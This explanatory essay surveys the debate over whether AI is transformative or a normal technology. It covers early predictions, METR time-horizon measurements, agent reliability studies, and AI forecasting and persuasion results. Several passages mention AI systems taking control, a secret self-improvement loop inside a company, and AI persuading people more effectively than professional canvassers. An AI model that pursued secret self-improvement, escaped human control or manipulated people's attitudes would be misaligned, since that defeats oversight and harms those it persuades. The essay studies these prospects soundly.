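# Transformative force or ordinary technology: the long dispute over AI and the choices that now depend on it

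## What the two views claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs and making plans. Most current attention goes to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, code and operate other software. Since the field began in the 1950s, people have held two views of where it will lead. One is that AI is unlike all earlier technology and will transform society quickly. The other is that AI is a powerful tool that will spread the way electricity and computers did.

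The idea that technology will bring a sudden break in history is older than AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and later expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. According to a 1958 recollection, ever-faster technology seemed to the mathematician John von Neumann to be approaching a "singularity", a point past which human affairs could not go on as before. Adams's date has passed, but many people still expect such a break, including many at the companies that build AI.

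The transformative view is that AI will change society faster and more deeply than any earlier technology, perhaps within years. The ordinary-technology view is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will unfold over decades and stay under human control. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses and that needs many further inventions and changes before it delivers its benefits. Electricity is the usual example.

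### The transformative view

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts the transformative view, but his *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) gives one of the clearest short statements of it, splitting it into three claims.

- Imminent self-improvement: within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and progress will then feed on itself. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement.
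- Imminent superintelligence: the loop will quickly produce systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task.
- Imminent transformation: electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but superintelligence will change the world very soon after it arrives. Some proponents expect a century of technological progress inside a decade, or economic growth faster than any on record.

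The claims lean on one another. Somebody who gives self-improvement a 60% chance, superintelligence 60% if self-improvement happens, and transformation 60% if superintelligence follows, should give the whole sequence about 22%. (Other routes exist. Human researchers might reach superintelligence without the loop, so 22% is not a ceiling on transformation itself.)

Williams takes the case seriously because of the trends behind it. The most cited trend is in the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He reports that the horizon on software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or about threefold a year, and closer to every three or four months since 2024, or eightfold to sixteenfold a year. He also points to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters,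 people with a proven record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

The best-known defender of the transformative view is the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. Its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* puts the start of the self-improvement loop two to ten years away, a range that extends to the mid-2030s.

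### The ordinary-technology view

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay's title became the other camp's usual slogan. Narayanan and Kapoor offer it as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and a reader can accept any one of these without the others.

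In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor describe today's AI as a tool, and they think that picturing it as a humanlike mind gives people a poor understanding of its effects on society. They predict that the large economic and social effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will stay in control even of AI far more advanced than today's. A growing share of human work would then consist of directing and checking AI. They recommend treating AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires neither drastic policy measures nor a technical breakthrough. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt. Measures designed to contain a superintelligence would, they think, make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

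The word "normal" misleads many people because it sounds like "minor". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they say so at the start of the essay. In a 2026 interview with the political writer Yascha Mounk, Narayanan again denied being an AI skeptic and compared the coming change in mental work to what the industrial revolutions did to mechanical work. Mounk objected, reasonably, that something on the scale of electricity still feels abnormal. Narayanan's answer depended on how long the change takes. If it takes a year or two, retraining and ordinary policymaking are too slow to be of use. If it takes decades, the familiar tools can work, although governments will have to use them faster than they did with social media.

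Audrey Watters (2026), who belongs to neither camp, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She notes that the two men behind it had published a book called *AI Snake Oil* a year earlier, and that calling AI "normal" is very different, at least rhetorically, from calling it snake oil.

A second misreading is that the ordinary-technology view depends on AI progress stalling. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reply that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a bad model release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This protects the view from one kind of refutation, but it also means that very little of what AI companies announce can count for or against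 it. Evidence that could test it has to come from workplaces, markets and institutions, and it arrives late.

The two sides disagree about how fast change will come, whether AI will remain a tool or begin to act on its own, and whether the history of earlier technologies is any guide to AI.

### The chain from capability to effect

Both camps can agree on the steps by which an AI system comes to matter. Narayanan lists four in the World Bank slides *AI as Normal Technology*. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps of their own. Finally, society adapts, and software that used to be the same for everyone is tailored to each user.

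Each step has its own measure. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, measure the method. Studies of how much a product helps its users measure the product, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics reflect the adaptation. Much confusion comes from treating a measure of one step as a measure of another. For example, an AI system that passes the bar exam is evidence of progress in methods, but the result doesn't show that it can do a lawyer's job, because, as Narayanan remarks, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

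Economists call the last two steps diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and households after its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that every step has its own speed limits because of bottlenecks, which are slow or scarce inputs that hold back the whole result however much the other inputs improve. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, nine of them for trials, an AI that does the remaining year's work in an afternoon still leaves a nine-year wait.

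The chain raises four questions, in order. Can machines match human ability in every area? Can AI speed up its own development? How long do new abilities take to spread through the economy? How much would growth and work change once they had spread?

Some on the transformative side think only the question about ability matters. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the debate comes down to whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it covers the full human range. If it can, jobs disappear almost by definition. This is a fair point about the eventual outcome, but it gives little indication of the timing, which a person choosing a degree or a pension needs to know.

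The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has a stronger reply, because it deals with diffusion directly. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not cautious ones such as hospitals. Its argument rests mostly on three adopters: the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. An AI company faces little regulation and knows its own systems well, so it can put a new model to work on AI research at once. If that research then yields superintelligence, the project expects it to help clear the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this account, AI can begin to speed up its own development with almost no diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in law, in organisations and in the need to experiment on the real world, and that an AI cannot remove those by improving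 its own design. The central disagreement is therefore whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove most of the bottlenecks.

Both sides can find support for their view in a forecast from 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the technical predictions were eerily accurate, but add that the predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded.

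### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini wrote shortly before the two rival texts of April 2025, and their scheme covers a longer period of the dispute. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", then divide each group by how much its members claim to know.

| Position | What its holders maintain | Figures whom Fisher and Severini place there |
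|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | Radical change is inevitable | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Weak transformationalist | Radical change is likely, with no guarantee | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Long-range forecasting is worthwhile, but the transformationalists use the wrong models | Theodore Modis, Graeme Snooks |
| Strong skeptic | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead, or machine intelligence faces obstacles of principle | John Searle, Colin McGinn, Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu |

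A strong transformationalist is certain about the future, whereas a strong skeptic often refuses to predict it at all. The economist Acemoglu, for example, declined to estimate AI's effects beyond ten years. AI 2027 gives ranges and probabilities, so it belongs with Bostrom in the weak transformationalist row. Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit well in any row, because they expect a transformation of sorts, which skeptics are supposed to doubt, but decline to describe the world beyond a certain horizon, as a strong skeptic would.

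According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position has to answer three questions, if only by assumption.

Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it? Searle and McGinn doubted the possibility on philosophical grounds.

What time frame suits a technological prediction? Kurzweil draws his curve from the Big Bang onward. Most academic economists would not dream of it.

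The two authors offer a simple model of technology's long-run path, which compares the growth of bottlenecks with the growth of innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, each advance is harder than the last and progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress stays steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and growth compounds, as transformationalists expect. Economists' closest measure of such progress is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A bakery that sells 5% more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised it by 5%.

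The long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis shows how hard it is to settle from data which path technology will follow. Kurzweil fits exponential curves to technology, while Modis fits S-curves, which rise just as steeply at first and then level off. Nobody can tell the two apart halfway up. Modis once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now near 92%. His error does not show that Kurzweil was right, because the share of people online cannot exceed 100%.

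Fisher and Severini conclude that none of the three questions can be answered with scientific proof, and that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they need a favourable answer to all three. The point about the burden holds for anyone who claims certainty, but it has less force against someone who claims a 30% chance, which would be reason enough to prepare for an upheaval on that scale.

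### How far apart the camps really are

Readers who find both sides half right tend to look for a position in between. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this is harder than it looks. They describe each view as a worldview, a set of assumptions, vocabulary and habits of reading evidence that support each other, and they think mixing the two risks producing a muddle. They accept that, for the same reason, if they are wrong they will probably be wrong wholesale, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Yet in the same guide they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set and not the other. The parts of their view therefore seem less dependent on each other than the word "worldview" suggests.

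Williams divides the views differently, leaving plenty of room for positions in the middle. He says each of the three transformative claims combines a view about where AI is heading with one about speed and scale. The sceptics he respects accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever a human can, but they expect slower self-improvement, patchier and weaker superintelligence, and more gradual social change. He thinks even their best arguments don't challenge the direction, and none is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right. He counts Narayanan among these sceptics, but the fit is imperfect. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea, so their disagreement goes beyond timing.

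At a workshop in July 2025, some members of the two camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then brought the two writing teams together and wrote a first draft of the views they shared. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement.

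The most important of them is conditional on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The signatories mean systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. They all agree that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist, and that things will not be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys one within the next decade. Their main disagreement is about whether and when strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will produce it in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because it needs long feedback from the real world, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The three AI 2027 authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

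The two sides largely agree about the next few years. They think AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical. They want independent audits and governments that understand the technology, and they think a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

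One of the shared forecasts already looks less safe, with more than two years left to run. The signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year, Williams reports, an AI system had produced a computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. It is debatable whether a proof counts as science and how independently the system worked.

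### Acting without knowing who is right

Households have to make decisions about their careers and savings before the dispute is settled, so they have to rely on probabilities. Most people hold much of their wealth as human capital, the earning power they build through education, training and experience. Its value depends on what employers will still pay humans to do. The return on savings depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. An account that pays 5% while prices rise 3% earns about 2% in real terms.

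An action's break-even probability is the probability of the transformative view above which the action is worth taking. Suppose an action gains G if the transformative view is right and loses L if the ordinary-technology view is right. If p is the probability of the transformative view, the action has a positive expected gain when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or when p is greater than L ÷ (G + L). For example, an action that would gain $40,000 if the transformative view is right and lose $10,000 if the ordinary-technology view is right breaks even at 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20%. Someone who gives the transformative view a 25% chance should take that action, even though they think the view is probably wrong. This calculation assumes that a dollar is equally useful in both futures, which would be false if AI puts an end to money, as some technology leaders predict.

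## Whether machines can match human ability

The likelihood that the transformative view is right depends first on whether machines can do everything that people do by thinking. People have argued about this since the first electronic computers. Over 75 years, the argument has moved from what is possible in principle to what AI systems can do in everyday work.

### Turing's case

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early case for machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. If a machine could play this game well enough, Turing saw little point in arguing over whether it really thought.

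Turing based his reasoning on his own mathematical result that a digital computer with enough memory can imitate any machine that moves in steps between separate states. The brain does not quite work this way, because nerve signals vary continuously, but Turing thought a computer could approximate it closely enough that the judge in his imitation game would never notice. If he was right, some program exists that would answer as a person does, though his argument does not show how to find it. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, which is closer to how companies build language models today than most of what researchers tried in the next thirty years.

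Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions. No program came close around 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a particular kind of person. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, so they picked out the machine in only 27% of games. Few people treat the result as proof of human-level ability, since five minutes of chat is a small sample of what people can do.

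In a lecture of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing asked what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He said they would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". People should expect them to take control at some stage, he said. The main parts of the transformative view therefore existed before any program could play chess well.

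Later transformationalists often didn't specify the method either. Fisher and Severini report that Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that people could be surer that the great change would come than of how it would come, and that how it came was unimportant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the prediction conditional on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible at all. The critics challenged the method, and for decades their arguments were much stronger.

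### Four predictions with a ten-year deadline

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell had real results behind them when they began to make forecasts. With the programmer Cliff Shaw they had built a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) they made four predictions for the next ten years. (Simon was much calmer about jobs than about ability.)

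| What Simon and Newell expected by 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997, 29 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra from the 1930s, but people had posed the problem and few outside the field knew of it |
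| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach, but critics never reached a common verdict, so the prediction has no clear date |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | It failed as worded: psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information, but most of their theories are not programs |

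The theorem prediction looks far stronger after 2026. Besides the Millennium Prize proof that Williams describes, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A computer check leaves little room for a wrong step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. If the proof stands, the theorem is clearly "important", but it is less clear that it was "discovered" by a machine, since Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859.

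Simon and Newell were right about what machines would achieve in chess and mathematics, but wrong about when. In 1958 they predicted a machine chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Such errors matter to people making plans. Someone who read their article at 25 would have been 64 when Deep Blue won.

### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field before those ten years were up in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and did so again in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

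1. A computer program works by applying explicit rules to explicit facts.
2. Skilled people mostly do not follow such rules. They have a feel for the situation, which comes from practice and from having a body and needs.
3. Nobody can turn this feel into rules, because every rule needs another rule to settle when it applies, and so on without end.
4. So no program will match a skilled person.

If the argument works, there are many things machines cannot do, including conversing fluently, driving in traffic and playing expert chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat Dreyfus at chess. The following year Seymour Papert of MIT replied to Dreyfus's paper with a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

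Turing had already given a better answer in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, which are regularities in how a person's body works, whether or not the person knows them. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct but still be subject to laws of behaviour, which a machine could imitate.

A neural network is, roughly, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its makers show it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the outputs come close to the right ones. The computer still applies explicit rules of arithmetic, but nobody writes the rules for recognising a face or continuing a conversation, and nobody could. Dreyfus was therefore right about the method that most researchers used in his day, and the programs of hand-written rules that companies bought in the 1980s were brittle largely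 for the reasons he gave. His conclusion about machines in general does not follow, because it assumes that the skill itself must be written as explicit rules, when only the underlying arithmetic is.

Hubert Dreyfus knew about neural networks, and in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) he doubted that, without something like a human body and human needs, they would generalise from examples as people do. That doubt has held up poorly for language and images. It is more plausible for physical work, where practice with a body may be hard to replace with text.

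### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The Science Research Council, which funded British research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI research. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), was harsh, and British funding for AI fell sharply after it. Lighthill's main complaint was that methods that worked on toy problems broke down on real ones. The programs of the time searched through combinations of steps, and each extra step multiplied the number of combinations. The only remedy he saw was for people to supply detailed knowledge of each problem. He argued that the intelligence would then come from the people, and the program would be useless for anything else.

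A robot that can choose among ten actions at each step has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible five-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second can check them all in a tenth of a second, but it would need about 32 years to check all 10¹⁵ plans of 15 steps. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

Now suppose the robot has some sense of which actions are worth considering and looks at only two at each step. Fifteen steps then give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sequences, which the slow computer can check in about a thirtieth of a second. But the robot has to get this sense from somewhere. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on television, said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He was right, but knowing about the problem did not give a robot the sense it needed.

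Machines can learn to guide their own searches. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so a program cannot search every possible sequence of moves. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to pick out the few moves worth examining. Its successor AlphaZero learned to do this in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games to copy. This contradicts Lighthill's claim that the guidance has to come from people. Some problems have no pattern for a network to learn, and these still have too many possibilities to search. But people cannot solve them either, so a machine does not need to solve them to match human ability.

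### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle granted that machines might do everything Dreyfus and Lighthill had said they could not. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the book directs, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of the Chinese.

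1. Programs manipulate symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have thoughts with meaning.
3. Manipulating symbols by form is not enough to produce meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms, to connect the symbols with things in the world. Searle replied that the camera would only send in more symbols. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Language models are something like a real version of the room, but no AI system could settle it, because the thought experiment assumes from the outset that the answers are perfect.

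For the same reason, Searle could be right without changing any economic forecast. Suppose a firm pays a translator $60 to answer a letter in Chinese, and a machine does the job for $2. If customers can't tell the answers apart, the translator will lose the work even if the machine understands nothing. Searle's argument rules out understanding that comes merely from running a program, and neither growth nor wages depend on that. If a system without understanding were bound to make mistakes on unusual questions, that would matter a good deal economically. But this is a testable claim about performance, and Searle's thought experiment doesn't support it, because the room he imagines never makes a mistake.

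### What AI systems can do now

Since the 2010s the main evidence has come from measuring what AI systems can do, and cautious forecasters have had a poor record. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold, solving five of the six problems.

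If someone had put equal trust in the superforecasters, who said 2.3%, and a rival who said 25%, they should trust the rival about eleven times as much on this subject after the gold medals, since 25 divided by 2.3 is about 11. This is only one event, and Olympiad problems are short and have answers that an examiner can mark. But low expectations are clearly not a safe default.

The time horizon covers a wider range of work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the usual measurements and explains them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do well over a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a human needs, the curve has the form

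p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour result ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few remained that could show its limit. METR had already added tasks in January 2026 to keep up, and by May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

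The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended, and systems usually finish far sooner than people do. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be, and METR thinks someone who knew the work would often be quicker. All the tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

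On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of measurements that added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. The working-week figure is therefore less certain than the 3-hour figure for GPT-5.

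*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that such a pace implies at least one of three things: AI could exhaust these tests without reaching general intelligence, progress will soon slow, or general intelligence will arrive in the late 2020s. The post's guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand the training method behind the recent gains. By METR's measure, it has not slowed yet. Sceptics would now help their case most by showing that AI can exhaust the tests and still lack important human abilities.

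The open-ended tasks in METR's update give them some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. There are still too few such tasks to show a trend.

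The difference probably comes from how the models are trained. Companies improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with code or a formal proof, and hard when success is slow to appear or a matter of taste. Zvi reports the Riemann proof in the same newsletter where he calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

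### Messy work

Most jobs include a lot of work that no computer can grade, so critics have asked from the beginning how far METR's figures apply to those jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a result from METR's first study, which rated tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder than test questions. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. The result shows that a gap existed, but those models are now old, so it is weak evidence of the gap's present size.

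*Research acceleration* (2026) uses OpenAI's more current records of its own staff's work to estimate how often the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, complete real research jobs unaided. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on jobs of around two or three hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's test tasks. Critics can fairly cite the current level of success, but believers can fairly reply that the rate on the longer jobs nearly tripled in seven months.

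*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, estimates how long a real job can be if AI has to succeed 80% of the time. Using company data, Naam gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length more than a hundredfold.

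Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold applied, OpenAI's 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Even the full gap is only about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's pace, so AI at work would run a year and a half behind AI in tests. This holds only if AI's performance at real work improves as fast as its test scores, and Naam says it doesn't. He finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Four months is a short period on which to base a trend, and the next few releases of company data will be better evidence than either side's extrapolation.

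AI has been useful inside the companies despite its weaknesses in messy work. METR has separately estimated that development at Anthropic now runs very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### Reliability

Employers also care whether a system that succeeded yesterday will succeed again today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure this separately from ability. Narayanan is one of the authors. They borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering, where an average success rate would never satisfy an inspector, and divided reliability into four parts:

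- consistency, which is doing the same thing when the same task comes round again;
- robustness, which is coping with a failed connection or a reworded request;
- predictability, which is knowing when one is likely to be wrong;
- safety, which here means only that failures do limited damage.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Suppose one agent always succeeds at five tasks out of ten and always fails at the other five, while another succeeds at each of the ten half the time. Both succeed 50% of the time overall, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. An employer could give the first agent the five tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but somebody would have to check all of the second agent's work.

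The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and made the tools fail at random. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Models handled broken tools well but rephrased requests badly, the opposite of what most people would expect. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on the assistant tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. The newest models broke customer-service rules much less often than older ones, and their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

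This evidence calls for some caution. Two of the study's authors are leading defenders of the ordinary-technology view, although they report the improvements as well as the failures, and they corrected a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier version. The study uses only two sets of tasks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. The consistency score also treats an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent, so a model's score can fall when it starts to solve hard tasks some of the time. This may be part of why small models often scored as well as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues attribute it to large models having more ways to approach a task.

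The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. On METR's curve, those figures imply a slope, b, of about 0.58. A model with the same slope would need a 50% horizon of about 2,600 hours, more than a working year, to succeed at one-hour tasks 99% of the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, is six doublings short of that, or 22 months at METR's latest pace. This is a rough estimate from noisy figures and applies only to tidy software tasks. But it shows how both camps can be right about the present, because horizons can grow very fast while systems remain too unreliable to run unsupervised.

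How much an AI system's errors matter depends on the job. An assistant that gets 90% of its tasks right is helpful to a programmer who reads its work. If it had to do ten such tasks in a row on its own, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming its errors are independent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes because a person checks the output before it does any harm.

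### Forecasting and persuasion

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in these areas. Nobody, however clever, can forecast a fair coin toss with better than 50% accuracy, and an election a year away may be partly random in the same way. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about these tasks, they may also be wrong about how far human ability can be exceeded in other fields.

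Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence. The website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer the same questions about coming events. In the summer 2025 cup, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth. An AI system has since won one of these cups outright, so the best systems can now compete with the best individual entrants. Many people did not expect this so soon.

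The prediction as worded still stands, though less securely than before. It concerns geopolitical events, while the cup also includes questions on business, technology and other subjects. It also gives most weight to teams of trained forecasters, while the winner of a cup has beaten individuals, many of them amateurs. The cup rewards persistence as well as judgment, and a program can revise every answer daily, which most people don't have time to do. One season's winner among hundreds of entrants has usually had some luck too. Two or three wins in a row, on political questions alone and against an organised team of superforecasters, would refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

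The evidence on persuasion is stronger and fits the prediction less well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) first found that AI changed people's attitudes more than lay persuaders and elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The AI moved attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 7.5. It also raised more in charitable donations. Participants rated it higher on all seven ways of encouraging a gift that the researchers had listed in advance, which included stirring emotion and explaining what the money would achieve.

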